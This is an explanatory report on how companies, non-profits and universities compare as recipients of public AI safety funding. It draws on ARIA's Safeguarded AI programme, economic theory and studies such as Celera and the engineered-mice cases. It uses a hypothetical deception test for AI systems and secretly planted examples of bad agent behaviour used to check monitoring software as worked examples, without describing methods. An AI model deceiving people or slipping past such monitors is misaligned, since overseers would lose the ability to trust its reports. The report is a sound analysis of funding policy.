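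ARIA made the decision quickly. Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should stop, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that ARIA could pull out so close to the application deadline.

His explanation concerns the value of the research. He neither blames the applicants' governance plans nor says how good they were. In April, ARIA had warned that it might fund nobody if no team gave it enough confidence. The cancellation therefore doesn't settle the main practical question of whether any organisation could have satisfied ARIA on governance and still attracted first-rate engineers and £3.6 million.

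ARIA had refused to let a company host TA2, but then dropped TA2 largely because it expected frontier AI to provide similar capabilities. Most frontier models come from companies, so those capabilities would come without the special board, the protected non-profit status or the release process that ARIA had asked for.

ARIA later cancelled the planned second stage of TA3 as well. It explains on its current *Safeguarded AI* page that the original plan assumed high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available, and that rapid progress had disproved this. If dangerous capabilities will soon be widely available, restricting one non-profit's version of them achieves less. This is a good argument against strict controls on work that others will soon reproduce, but it doesn't apply well to a discovery that only the funded team has made, because withholding it could still give others time to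 prepare.

### Who received money in the rest of the programme

The theory strand of TA1 went mostly to universities. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for that strand lists 22 projects. Universities lead 16 of them, including three at Oxford and two at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. The other six went to three research organisations (ALTER, Topos Research UK and the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification), a company called Hashberg Ltd and two independent researchers. These are counts of projects, so the universities' share of the money could be higher or lower.

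Universities are well suited to the theory work, which is to define mathematical languages for describing the world and stating proofs. Many of the mathematicians who can do this already work there, and ARIA wants the result to be a document about as long as a dissertation. Publishing the work would give little help to anyone who wants to misuse AI, and several groups can try rival approaches at once. ARIA drew a similar contrast when it planned its work on AI and society. It expected to fund several academic groups to do open-access research, more like the theory strand than "the single effort of TA2".

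The first stage of TA3 was more mixed. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that there were nine teams. One TA3 project has leaders from HASH, a start-up, who interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains before choosing where AI might help. A company has good reason to do this kind of work well, because the people it interviews may become its customers.

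After the change of plan, ARIA turned to cybersecurity. It wanted "blue teams" to build important software with computer-checkable proofs of its security, and a "red team" to attack what they built. Each blue team would receive £2.5–3.5 million and the red team £2–3 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. ARIA says on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it will announce the successful teams in the coming months, so there is no breakdown by legal form yet. A follow-up call on the same page is open to universities, companies and non-profits.

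ARIA reversed its position on spin-offs between the two competitions. TA2 applicants had to explain how they would stop technology from leaving through a spin-off. In the first cybersecurity call, ARIA looked for teams that could get their work into widespread use, and counted spin-offs as one way to do it. Both positions make sense, because secure software protects more people when more organisations use it, whereas the TA2 system could have become more dangerous as it spread.

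This suggests that the form of organisation should depend on what should happen to the results. Universities suit theory that anyone may read, and companies suit tools that need customers. If somebody may have to withhold the results, it makes sense to look first at who controls the organisation. The evidence is limited, though. ARIA's choices show what it thought would work, and it never ran the one strand in which it restricted the form of organisation. The universities' large share of the theory projects may also reflect who applied. And by the time of the cybersecurity call, ARIA was under more time pressure and was replacing Dalrymple with Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start.

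ARIA might have excluded fewer organisations by splitting TA2 between separate teams. An AI assistant that helps engineers describe a power grid seems less dangerous than a method for training very capable control systems, and a university could perhaps have worked on the assistant openly. ARIA rejected this because it thought the parts depended too closely on one another to be split. As a result, the strictest governance requirements applied to all of TA2, including any parts that would have been safe to publish.

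The bar also delayed the research. ARIA first advertised for a non-profit host in August 2024 and planned for the main research to begin in early 2026. An established company or university already had staff, buildings and a legal identity, so it could probably have started sooner. By the autumn of 2025, the new organisation did not yet exist, and AI progress had removed much of the reason for the project.

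## What does economic theory say about which form suits which research?

Economic theory generally favours companies for work whose quality a funder can check, non-profits for work where the recipient could cut corners unnoticed, and universities for research that is far from a usable product. These conclusions come from four models, whose assumptions don't always hold for publicly funded safety research. The method of payment also matters, because a grant that repays only audited costs largely removes one of the main reasons for preferring a non-profit.

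### When buyers cannot judge what they get

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that non-profits arise where buyers cannot judge quality, a problem he called contract failure. Buyers who receive poor goods can normally complain, sue or go elsewhere, but someone who pays for a parent's nursing care, or gives money to feed strangers abroad, often can't tell what the money bought. A company's owners could deliver less than they promised and keep the difference. The people who run a non-profit cannot pay themselves the surplus, so they have less reason to cheat, and wary buyers prefer non-profits for that reason.

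*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) gives the example of nursing homes. For-profit homes apparently used more sedatives than non-profit ones, because sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm.

A government that funds safety research is in much the same position as the donor. It pays, but the benefits go to people who use AI systems and do not know whether the research was any good. The comparison works less well when a government buys something for its own use. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a critique of Hansmann, argues that contract failure helps explain non-profits that serve donors but not those that serve customers. On that view, Hansmann's argument applies better to a research grant than to an evaluation that AISI buys and can inspect.

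### How a contractor can cut quality without breaking the contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares a private contractor with a government employee. It leaves out non-profits, so it applies most directly to whether a government should hire its own safety researchers or pay a company.

The government first agrees a price for a basic service, such as running a prison. Nobody can foresee every situation, so the contract has gaps. The manager can then put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. The government can see what the manager is doing but couldn't prove it to a court. What happens next depends on who controls the facility:

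- A contractor can cut costs without permission, keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm to quality.
- A contractor who improves quality has to negotiate for extra payment. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. An improvement worth £100,000 that takes £60,000 of effort will therefore not happen, because the contractor would receive only £50,000.
- A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change. This prevents harmful cost-cutting, but the employee gets at most half of any gain, and less if the government could use the idea without its inventor.

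In symbols, effort *e* saves c(e) and does b(e) of harm to quality. Society does best if the manager stops when another £1 of effort saves only £1 after subtracting the harm, which is when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The contractor ignores the harm and carries on until c′(e) = 1.

Costs are therefore always lower with a contractor, but quality may be higher or lower. Government staff are better when the harm from cost-cutting is almost as large as the savings, and either new ideas matter little or staff have nearly as much incentive as a contractor to produce them. A contractor is better when the harm is small, or when a contract can prevent it and new ideas matter a lot.

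Hart and colleagues give the example of a privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey. The contract specified what types of worker the company should hire, but the company still employed guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses. Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons, however, because a government can insist that weapons pass well-defined performance tests and because innovation matters enormously in weapons design.

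Their assumption that government managers are easier to replace than private ones, and so have weaker incentives, is open to dispute. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes the weak incentives to managers' lack of control and to governments' greater willingness to cover overspending. Under either explanation, government researchers would have less reason to innovate, but making their jobs more secure would help only if the problem is that they are easy to replace.

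### Giving up profit as a promise

Glaeser and Shleifer argue that even an entrepreneur who cares only about personal gain may start a non-profit, because giving up profit can make a promise of quality believable.

In their model, the entrepreneur chooses a legal form, sells a product and collects the money before deciding how good to make the product. Customers cannot enforce quality in court. Shoddy work saves money, but it also hurts the entrepreneur in non-financial ways, such as through a worse reputation or a guilty conscience.

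A company owner can take the money saved by cutting corners as cash, but the founder of a non-profit can enjoy it only as perks, such as a better office or longer holidays. Each £1 of perks is worth £*d* to the founder, where *d* is less than 1, because most people would rather have the cash. Since cutting corners brings a non-profit founder less benefit with the same personal downside, the non-profit produces better work. Customers expect this and pay more, so even a selfish founder may be better off choosing a non-profit.

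The founder has to weigh that higher price against the disadvantage of taking income as perks. Non-profit status looks attractive when customers care a lot about quality they cannot check, but much less so when the business is very profitable, because there is a limit to how many perks anyone wants. This is a problem for AI safety, where the technology that most needs a trustworthy owner might also be the most profitable.

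The promise also fails if the founder can collect the money, convert the non-profit into a company and keep the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made this difficult enough for the promise to be "pretty credible", although they acknowledged some abuses. ARIA had the same worry when it asked applicants how they would make non-profit status permanent.

An extension of the model covers unconditional donations. An extra £1 million does not change a company owner's behaviour, because the owner still wants the next pound of profit just as much. A non-profit manager who already has plenty of perks cares less about getting more, so a donation reduces the temptation to cut corners.

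However, the same reasoning implies that donors will give less to a non-profit that already has money. Glaeser and Shleifer mention City Year, an American youth service charity that struggled to find private donors, apparently because it already received a lot of public money. ARIA may have created a similar problem by asking the TA2 host to raise outside money on top of a large public award.

### Who would drop the replication?

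In this example, which uses invented numbers, a funder pays a research team a fixed sum to develop a test for deception in AI systems. The team promises to repeat its main experiment on a second system to find out whether the result was a fluke. Skipping this replication would save £100,000 but cost the public £300,000, because developers would rely on a test that may not work. Any manager who broke the promise would suffer harm to their reputation and conscience equivalent to losing £60,000.

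| | Company owner | Non-profit manager |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from dropping the replication | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Value of that saving to the manager | £100,000 | £40,000 |
| Cost in reputation and conscience | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Net result of cheating | Gains £40,000 | Loses £20,000 |

The owner drops the replication, but the non-profit manager runs it. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, the manager's *d* is 0.4. The harm here is three times the saving. Hart and colleagues exclude cases in which the harm exceeds the saving, though they say such cases would be easy to analyse.

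The non-profit is safer only up to a point. If dropping the replication saved £200,000, the non-profit manager would value that at £80,000 and cheat too. The result also depends on both managers having the same £60,000 to lose. In the original example, a non-profit manager who stood to lose only £30,000, perhaps because nobody outside the organisation would find out, would gain £10,000 by cheating.

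*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) makes a broader objection. It finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that comparing the two managers' personal gains from cheating is the wrong method. That criticism applies to the table, which shows how the non-distribution constraint could help but can't establish that real non-profits cheat less.

The value of £40,000 is also questionable, because it depends on perks being the only thing the manager can spend the saving on. A manager who believes in the mission might spend it on another research project, perhaps one that is more prestigious or that a donor favours. If that project were worth £80,000 to the manager, the manager's net gain from dropping the replication would be £20,000. Nobody would get richer, but the public would still lose the replication, just as it would if a professor used the money to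 produce another paper.

### What changes if the funder repays only audited costs?

Suppose the funder now repays only the costs that an auditor can confirm. A team that drops the replication can't claim the £100,000, so cheating would cost the company owner £60,000 and bring in nothing. The non-profit manager would have nothing to gain either, so legal form would no longer affect this decision.

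AISI's and ARIA's cost-only grants already remove much of this temptation. Fixed payments for reaching milestones can bring it back, because a team that spends less than the payment may keep the difference.

Repaying costs, however, gives the team little reason to economise. Hart and colleagues note that American hospitals historically received their costs plus a margin, which proved extremely expensive. And an auditor can confirm from the accounts that researchers spent three months on a replication, but not that they did it carefully.

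The conflict of interest then concerns what the team publishes and who owns the results. Suppose the company runs the replication and the test fails on the second system. If the company sells a monitoring product based on the test, publishing could cost it £200,000 in sales. The owner then has a reason to delay the paper or describe the failure vaguely, even though the accounts are perfect. If the replication succeeds, the owner may want to patent an improved version of the test instead of releasing it.

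A company might withhold a result to protect its shareholders. A non-profit has no shareholders, but it might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the AI developer lending it computers. Cost audits don't address either problem, so the funder also needs terms on publication and ownership.

### When should research leave the university?

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, give a reason for doing research in universities that applies whether or not a company could patent the results. In their model, university scientists choose their own direction, while a company can tell its scientists what to do. Scientists value this freedom, so universities can pay them less, but they may choose to work on something else.

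A project has several stages, and all of them must succeed before there is a product to sell. At each stage, the scientist learns whether the practical work needed to move the project forward is also the most interesting work. A university scientist does the practical work only if it is also the most interesting, while a company scientist has to do it either way and wants higher pay in return.

At the final stage, a company is the better choice if **pV > z**. At any earlier stage *i*, a company is better for that stage and all later ones if **pΠᵢ₊₁ > z**. The symbols mean:

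- *p* is the chance that a stage succeeds if the scientist does the practical work.
- *V* is the value of the finished product.
- *z* is the amount of money that would make up for having to do the less appealing work.
- Πᵢ₊₁ is the expected value of reaching the next stage, after paying future wages and assuming that the best type of organisation runs each later stage.

Let *α* be the chance that a scientist prefers the practical work. Moving a stage into a company raises the chance of success by (1 − α)p, because the company can redirect a scientist who would have done something else. It also raises the wage by (1 − α)z. The factor (1 − α) cancels, so the condition depends only on how the expected value of success compares with *z*.

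This example of a two-stage project also uses invented numbers. The finished product is worth £800,000, and each stage has a 50% chance of success if the scientist does the practical work. A university scientist costs £100,000 per stage and has an 80% chance of preferring the practical work. For a scientist who prefers other work, having to do the practical work is as bad as losing £150,000. There is a 20% chance of this, so a company that requires the practical work must pay an extra 20% of £150,000, which makes its wage £130,000 per stage.

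| | Value of the next step × 50% | Company's expected result | University's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final stage | £400,000 | £270,000 | £220,000 |
| First stage | £135,000 | £5,000 | £8,000 |

The value of £400,000 at the final stage is well above *z*, so a company should do that work. Finishing the first stage is worth £270,000, the expected value of the final stage when a company runs it. Half of that is £135,000, which is below *z*, so a university should do the first stage. On these assumptions, research should never move from a company back to a university, because each completed stage makes the project more valuable.

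The wage gap in the example is 30%. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's work on biologists with several job offers, which suggests that scientists give up roughly 20–30% of salary for more freedom. The true value could be higher, because such comparisons leave out scientists who would never consider a company job.

Moving research from universities to a company too early can do lasting damage. In one of the paper's calculations, the best plan for an eight-stage project keeps the first three stages in universities and has a 7.8% chance of eventual success. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because high wages lead it to hire too few scientists. A company may also ignore an unexpected discovery that could start a new line of research if any resulting product is too far off to justify the wages.

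Real organisations are less extreme than this. Aghion and colleagues mention that Google and 3M reportedly let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. But managers can take that freedom away once a project starts to look valuable, so a company's promise of freedom is weaker than a university's.

### How well do the models fit safety research?

The quality of much safety research is hard to verify, which strengthens the case for caution about companies. A contract for the deception test could hardly require the team to look as hard as possible for ways the test might fail.

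A developer also has no reason to complain about a safety test that misses deception, because the test gives it a reassuring score. Relatives may eventually notice that a nursing home is neglecting its patients, but a weak test could go unnoticed for years. In that case, the £60,000 figure for the cost of cheating in the replication example might be much too high, whatever the manager's legal form.

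Some safety work is far easier to check. A funder buying software to monitor AI agents could plant examples of bad behaviour, keep them secret from the supplier, and pay according to how many the software catches. This resembles weapons procurement, and a company may do such work very well. But the secret examples have to be realistic, or the supplier will be paid for catching the wrong things.

The right choice also depends on the funder's own expertise. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest governments that are bad at monitoring contracts will tend to deal with non-profits. A body such as AISI, which has its own AI researchers, could rerun part of an experiment and notice poor work. It can therefore take more risks with companies than a ministry that only reads the final report.

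Safety research also changes direction quickly. Hart and colleagues argue that governments should not contract out foreign policy, because they would have to renegotiate, and probably pay more, whenever circumstances changed. ARIA dropped its plans for TA2 within about 15 months of first advertising for a host. A government that expects to change its plans this often has a good reason to keep some researchers on its own staff, where it can give them new work. Short grants are another option, but they make recruiting harder.

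The university model fits early research on why AI systems deceive, since nobody knows which ideas will turn out to be useful. It fits less well in two respects:

- *V* is the value of a product that somebody can sell, so it stays low for a free deception test, however close the test is to completion. Being nearly finished is therefore not a sufficient reason to hand it to a company. A government could pay for the last stage itself, but it would then have to verify the quality.
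- A scientist may not have more freedom at a university. Some experiments need unreleased AI systems or huge amounts of computing power, which may be available only inside a large developer. The scientist could choose any question at the university but be unable to study some of the most important ones.

The academic emphasis on papers can also discourage scientists from maintaining a tool once it exists. A deception test needs regular updates as AI systems change, but later updates are unlikely to build anyone's reputation, and scientists who can choose their own work may find them dull. Rewarding scientists for citations may not help much, as Aghion and colleagues suggest this might encourage fads. A university could develop the test and then pass it to a company or a non-profit with permanent engineers, as long as the funder pays for the upkeep.

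Competition and reputation may also keep companies honest without a change of legal form. Hart and colleagues find that private suppliers perform ideally if customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers. Ghatak and Mueller (2010) report that when Michael Vlassopoulos added reputation to Glaeser and Shleifer's model in 2009, for-profit status could be the better choice.

In the replication example, suppose the company has a one-in-four chance of being caught, and would then lose future contracts worth £200,000 in profit. This adds an expected loss of £50,000 to the original £60,000, more than enough to cancel the owner's £40,000 gain. A start-up that expects to run out of money within months would care much less about future contracts, and so would a large developer that gets only a tiny part of its income from public funding.

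Outside certification can help when customers can't judge quality themselves. Diamond sellers are ordinary companies, but buyers can rely on the Gemological Institute of America to grade the stones. Glaeser and Shleifer think the institute is a non-profit partly to reassure buyers that sellers can't easily corrupt it. A safety funder could similarly pay a company to build a tool and a separate non-profit to test it, but would have to make sure the tester did not depend on the company for money or access.

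## What happened when other publicly funded research was placed in different hands?

The strongest evidence from other fields is about access to results. When results became easier to obtain, more scientists used them, often in new ways. Evidence that the source of funding matters is weaker, and very little evidence distinguishes companies, non-profits and universities when their funding and access rules are the same.

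The type of organization, its funding and its terms of access are hard to separate because they usually go together. A company tends to have investors and charge for access, while a university tends to have public money and publish its work. If a university's tool proves more useful than a company's, the reason could be that a university ran the project, that the public funded it or that the tool was free. The most informative studies are of cases where only one of these factors changed.

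### Celera and the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, a public consortium, began sequencing human genes (reading the order of the chemical letters in their DNA) in 1990. From 1996, its members had to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, started sequencing in 1999 and released an incomplete draft of the genome in 2001. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

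For up to two years, the sequences of some genes were available only from Celera. Anyone could view them for free after agreeing not to redistribute them or use them commercially, and academics could use them in non-commercial research and publish the results. Anyone planning a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for the database, even though they knew the sequences would soon be free. Universities and non-profits that bought access paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory.

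*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared Celera's 1,682 genes with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Celera. Part of the public project had gone straight for genes with known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams dealt with this in three ways:

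- She allowed for the number of papers on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000, before Celera's draft came out. This reduced the estimated loss of later research and products to between 20% and 30%.
- She followed each gene over time. Celera's restrictions went with 0.11 fewer papers per gene per year, about 45% of the average, and publication rose in the first year after a gene became free.
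- She compared Celera genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year it would be.

In the last of these comparisons, the two groups of genes soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year, but scientists continued to know less about the genes that had stayed restricted for longer. This is consistent with an extra year of restriction causing the permanent loss of a year's research.

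The timing of negotiations may have deterred companies from buying licences from Celera. A company developing a diagnostic test would want to agree terms before spending money on development, because afterwards Celera could demand a large share of the profit. But Celera seems to have negotiated mostly after the research was done, which is common. Williams cites an estimate that only 23% of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals are agreed beforehand. A small AI developer that builds on a company's safety test could face the same problem.

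The comparison among Celera genes is the most useful for a public funder because Celera had sequenced all of them, so its legal form cannot explain the difference. The change was that the public could get the data without Celera's conditions.

The public may still have been better off with Celera than without it. The Human Genome Project originally aimed to finish by 2005, but moved the date forward to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. Many observers credit the competition. If they are right, even the genes Celera restricted became freely available sooner than under the original plan. Williams did not weigh this gain against the lost research. She suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to release its data might have kept the benefit of the company's work without the restrictions.

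Gene patents seem to have done much less harm than Celera's contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so getting a patent is partly luck. On average, patents had no sizeable effect on later research or products.

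The difference is probably partly because a patent has to describe the invention publicly, whereas Celera put conditions on the data itself. A funder told that a recipient will "protect its intellectual property" therefore still needs to know whether other researchers will be able to see the result, and what they will have to sign first.

### When engineered mice became easier to get

Medical researchers often work with genetically altered mice. In the 1990s, DuPont, a chemicals company, held patents covering two kinds, Cre-lox and Onco mice. Researchers needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), America's main funder of medical research, negotiated new terms for academics in 1998 and 1999. Academics then needed only a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual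 property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

The agreements did not affect "knock-out" mice, which have a particular gene switched off, so Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) used these mice as a comparison in *Of Mice and Academics*. The researchers linked 2,171 types of mouse to the papers that first described them, then counted the later papers that cited those papers. Scientists normally cite the original paper when they use a mouse, so the citations show roughly who used each mouse and for what.

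After the agreements, Cre-lox and Onco mice attracted new researchers at new institutions, who accounted for most of the extra citations. Their papers also had subject keywords that had never appeared in earlier work on the same mouse. This makes sense because a laboratory with a licence can keep using it for familiar work, but few newcomers will pay a large fee to try an idea that may fail.

*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2010) reports that, for Cre-lox mice alone, the agreement raised the yearly level of public-sector research by 47%. This figure is based on only 28 original papers, compared with 1,895 for knock-out mice, so it's less certain than the size of the whole dataset might suggest.

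DuPont was a company before and after the agreements, and the mice were the same, so the study is good evidence about access, as long as DuPont and NIH did not time their agreements to coincide with a surge of interest in those particular mice. Murray and colleagues also found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, which is some evidence against the objection that inventors will stop inventing if they cannot charge. However, DuPont had already developed the underlying methods, so the result does not show whether a company would invest in the next method if it expected a government to press for cheap access.

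The history of knock-out mice also shows why legal form is a poor guide to openness. The technique came from the University of Utah and was patented too, but nobody enforced the patent against academics. The university and the company could both have legally restricted research, but only the company did. With one example of each, this could easily be chance, and another university might have chosen differently.

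### What companies and public researchers did with the same mice

Aghion et al. also looked at who was using the mice by dividing later papers and patents between the private and public sectors. They counted universities, government laboratories and non-profits as public.

Public researchers wrote nearly all the papers on knock-out mice. Fewer than 2.5% came from public–private collaborations, and companies published almost nothing on their own. But the two sectors took out about the same number of knock-out patents until 1998, when companies moved ahead. Company patenting dropped quickly after 2002, while public researchers kept publishing.

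This fits the theory that companies concentrate on the last steps towards a product while universities keep opening new lines of research. But some of the same economists had devised that theory, and the data are not a strong test of it. Companies often do research without publishing it, so a count of papers is a better measure of what they disclose than of what they know. Part of the drop in patenting may also not be real, because the data covered only patents granted by December 2009, and some later applications were probably still pending. That delay would affect public researchers too, so it is less likely to explain why company patenting fell faster.

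The study counts universities and independent non-profits together, so a funder cannot use it to choose between them. Companies and universities also chose their own projects rather than being assigned similar ones, and companies presumably chose projects they expected to sell.

### When university researchers lose public money

Universities take money from companies too, so a university's legal form does not guarantee open results. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studied what happened when researchers lost US federal funding and relied more on private sponsors. It combined grant records from 22 American universities with tax, patent and publication data for 2001–2017. The main sample had about 18,000 people, including students and support staff as well as professors.

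They looked for narrow fields, such as research on cardiovascular disease, in which federal funding had temporarily fallen by at least 40%. They then compared people who had previously received money in those fields with people whose fields had never suffered such a cut. For every 1,000 researchers affected, the estimates imply the following changes each year:

| Outcome | Change per 1,000 researchers | Relative change |
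|---|---|---|
| Researchers joining a new high-tech company | About 2 fewer | Down about 80% |
| Patents | About 4 more | Roughly doubled |
| Published papers | About 47 fewer | Down about 15% |

The papers that disappeared were mostly basic research, and tended to be the kind that leading journals publish and other researchers cite often. Later inventors rarely cited most of the additional patents. So the researchers were still producing results, but less of their work was open, and the patents were not especially valuable to others.

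This could be because they had less money or because the money came from somebody else. Total funding fell by 14%, and private funding rose by 29% in fields where companies paid for any research at all. A smaller budget could explain why there were fewer papers, but it's hard to see why it would double the number of patents.

Babina and colleagues think the contracts explain much of this. Federal grants generally left researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, while private sponsors usually obtained broad rights over what they paid for. When a company owned a patent, that company had funded the research in more than 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% under random matching.

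The rules on access therefore changed along with the source of money, so the study can't show what would happen if a company funded a university on the same terms as a federal agency. Such arrangements exist in AI safety. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, for example, reaches laboratories through a public programme, and may have a different effect from a contract that a laboratory signs directly with an AI developer.

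There are other reasons to be careful about applying these figures to AI. The count of papers comes from PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research, so it would miss much of computer science. All 22 universities are major research institutions, and the results concern people who lost funding suddenly. A professor who plans a partnership with a company over several years may negotiate better terms. The fall in start-ups also involves very small numbers, and it was only weakly statistically significant even among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the group where it was clearest.

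Still, researchers in this study started fewer companies when they relied more on private sponsors, perhaps because the sponsors owned the ideas. This is a warning for a government that wants national economic gain and might expect private sponsorship to make academics more entrepreneurial.

### Giving research grants to small companies

The United States funds research at small companies through a large grant programme called Small Business Innovation Research. Eleven federal agencies run it and a related programme for collaborations with research institutions, and the two together receive 3.65% of the federal research and development budget. Cohen et al. (2026) put the current limits at $305,000 for a first-phase award and $2 million for a second.

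*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied the Department of Energy's part of the programme. Officials ranked the applicants, so Howell could compare companies just above the cut-off with companies just below it, which should have been very similar. In an earlier version, she found that a first-phase grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. More than two-thirds of that effect came within two years. Winners also had more patents and higher revenue, and the benefits were greater for companies that were short of money.

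On average, the grants did not displace money that private investors would have provided anyway. The prestige of winning does not seem to explain the results, so the money itself probably helped companies develop their technology enough to interest investors.

The larger second-phase grants had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents weighted by citations, Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the NBER, an American network of economists. Nearly 40% of first-phase winners did not apply for a second-phase grant. This suggests that many of the most promising companies no longer needed the programme, leaving weaker ones to apply.

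This is an argument for safety funders to give start-ups small early awards and be more sceptical about large later ones. AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants, at up to £200,000, were in roughly the same range as the successful first-phase awards. But results from one energy programme may not apply to AI safety, and Santoleri et al. note that other rigorous studies of research grants to companies have had mixed results.

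The way a funder invites applications may also matter. *Opening Up Military Innovation* examines American defence grants to small companies. In some competitions applicants proposed their own ideas, and in others the funder specified the topic. Winning an open competition made companies more likely to obtain venture capital, patents and ordinary defence contracts, while winning one with a specified topic mainly helped them win more grants from the same programme. All the applicants were companies, so a funder could see quite different results without changing the type of organisation it paid.

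Venture capital and revenue are signs that a company is doing well, but a company can do well without benefiting the public. A safety start-up might attract investors by abandoning a free deception test and selling a monitoring product to banks. The start-up would count as a success on Howell's measures, although the public would have lost the test.

Companies' research can still help people outside the company. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studied the same Department of Energy programme. Some states top up federal grants to their own companies, which allowed Myers and Lanahan to estimate the effect of additional money. They estimated that for every patent a grant recipient produced, other inventors produced three more because knowledge from the funded research had spread. About 60% of this benefit stayed in the United States.

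The estimate is based on where patenting increased and in which technologies. It does not trace individual ideas from one inventor to another, and it covers only knowledge that ended up in patents. Still, it is evidence against the view that public money given to a company benefits only its shareholders. It also suggests that a good part of the gain goes abroad, even when a country funds only its own companies.

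### What nursing homes can tell a research funder

None of these studies compares companies with non-profits doing the same job. Nursing homes, where buyers also struggle to judge quality, offer that comparison on a large scale.

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured non-profit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three, while the rest had less consistent results. In the pooled results, non-profit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure sores. Non-profit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer breaches found by inspectors, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

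This advantage is modest, and legal form may not be its only cause. Non-profit homes may have richer residents, more donations or better locations, and researchers can adjust for only some of these differences. Homes also vary a good deal around the average, so a family choosing between two would learn more from visiting them than from asking about their legal status.

The comparison with nursing homes applies best to safety work that a funder buys at a fixed price. American nursing homes often receive a set amount per resident per day, so an owner who employs fewer nurses can keep the money saved. A company paid a fixed amount for a safety evaluation could likewise keep more of it by running fewer tests. There is less reason to expect such a gap between companies and non-profits when grants repay only audited costs.

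Research also differs from nursing in what can go wrong. A nursing home provides much the same care every day, and inspectors can count pressure sores. A safety team might produce one important result in three years, and its most serious failure could be releasing a discovery too early or keeping it to itself, a decision nursing homes don't face.

A direct comparison between organisational forms would be more useful but difficult to arrange. Focused research organisations, for example, are temporary teams that build a single tool or dataset. There are few of them, and each builds something different, so a university team is rarely doing the same work at the same time. A funder could create a fair comparison by paying a university and an independent non-profit to build similar tools under identical terms.

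### Form, money or access?

The studies differ in what they allow a funder to conclude, because each held different things constant:

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, comparing Celera genes | How long access was restricted | The company that sequenced them |
| Murray and colleagues | Academics' access to some mice | The patent owner and the type of mouse |
| Babina and colleagues | Amount and source of money, and probably contract terms | Researchers at universities |
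| Howell | Whether an applicant won a grant | All applicants were companies |
| Comondore and colleagues | Legal form, along with residents, location and income | The basic service |

These studies convincingly isolate the effect of access rules, but not the effects of funding source or legal form. Funding source seems to matter, but perhaps largely because private sponsors ask for more control over the results. The evidence on legal form is the weakest, and the best of it comes from a service very unlike research.

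This is a reason to settle the access terms before considering the type of recipient. If a government wants a deception test that every developer can use, a company that must release it may well serve the public better than a university that has promised a sponsor exclusive rights. The studies give no reason to reject the company merely because it has shareholders.

These studies are much less helpful when a result could be dangerous. Williams, like Murray and colleagues, counts it as a benefit when newcomers pick up a result quickly and use it in unexpected ways. If the result were a method of making AI systems deceive more effectively, that kind of uptake would be the harm a funder wanted to prevent. The evidence for open access therefore supports releasing the deception test, but it doesn't show which kind of organisation would know when to withhold a result.

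## How have the three forms performed in AI safety research itself?

Nobody seems to have compared a company, a non-profit and a university doing the same AI safety work on the same terms. Most of the evidence is counts of published papers. Leading companies' safety papers attract far more citations than universities', while universities publish more papers and pay more attention to some harms that customers are unlikely to notice. The main counts leave out independent non-profits, though many safety groups take that form.

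Since at least 2023, founders and researchers have debated on online forums which form to choose, but they have had little data to go on.

### The case for companies

Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* argues that too many safety projects become non-profits out of habit. A company can sell shares and reinvest its revenue, so it can grow much faster than an organisation that has to go back to its donors every few months. Manifund is itself a non-profit that runs a donation platform and covers most of its costs with a 5% fee.

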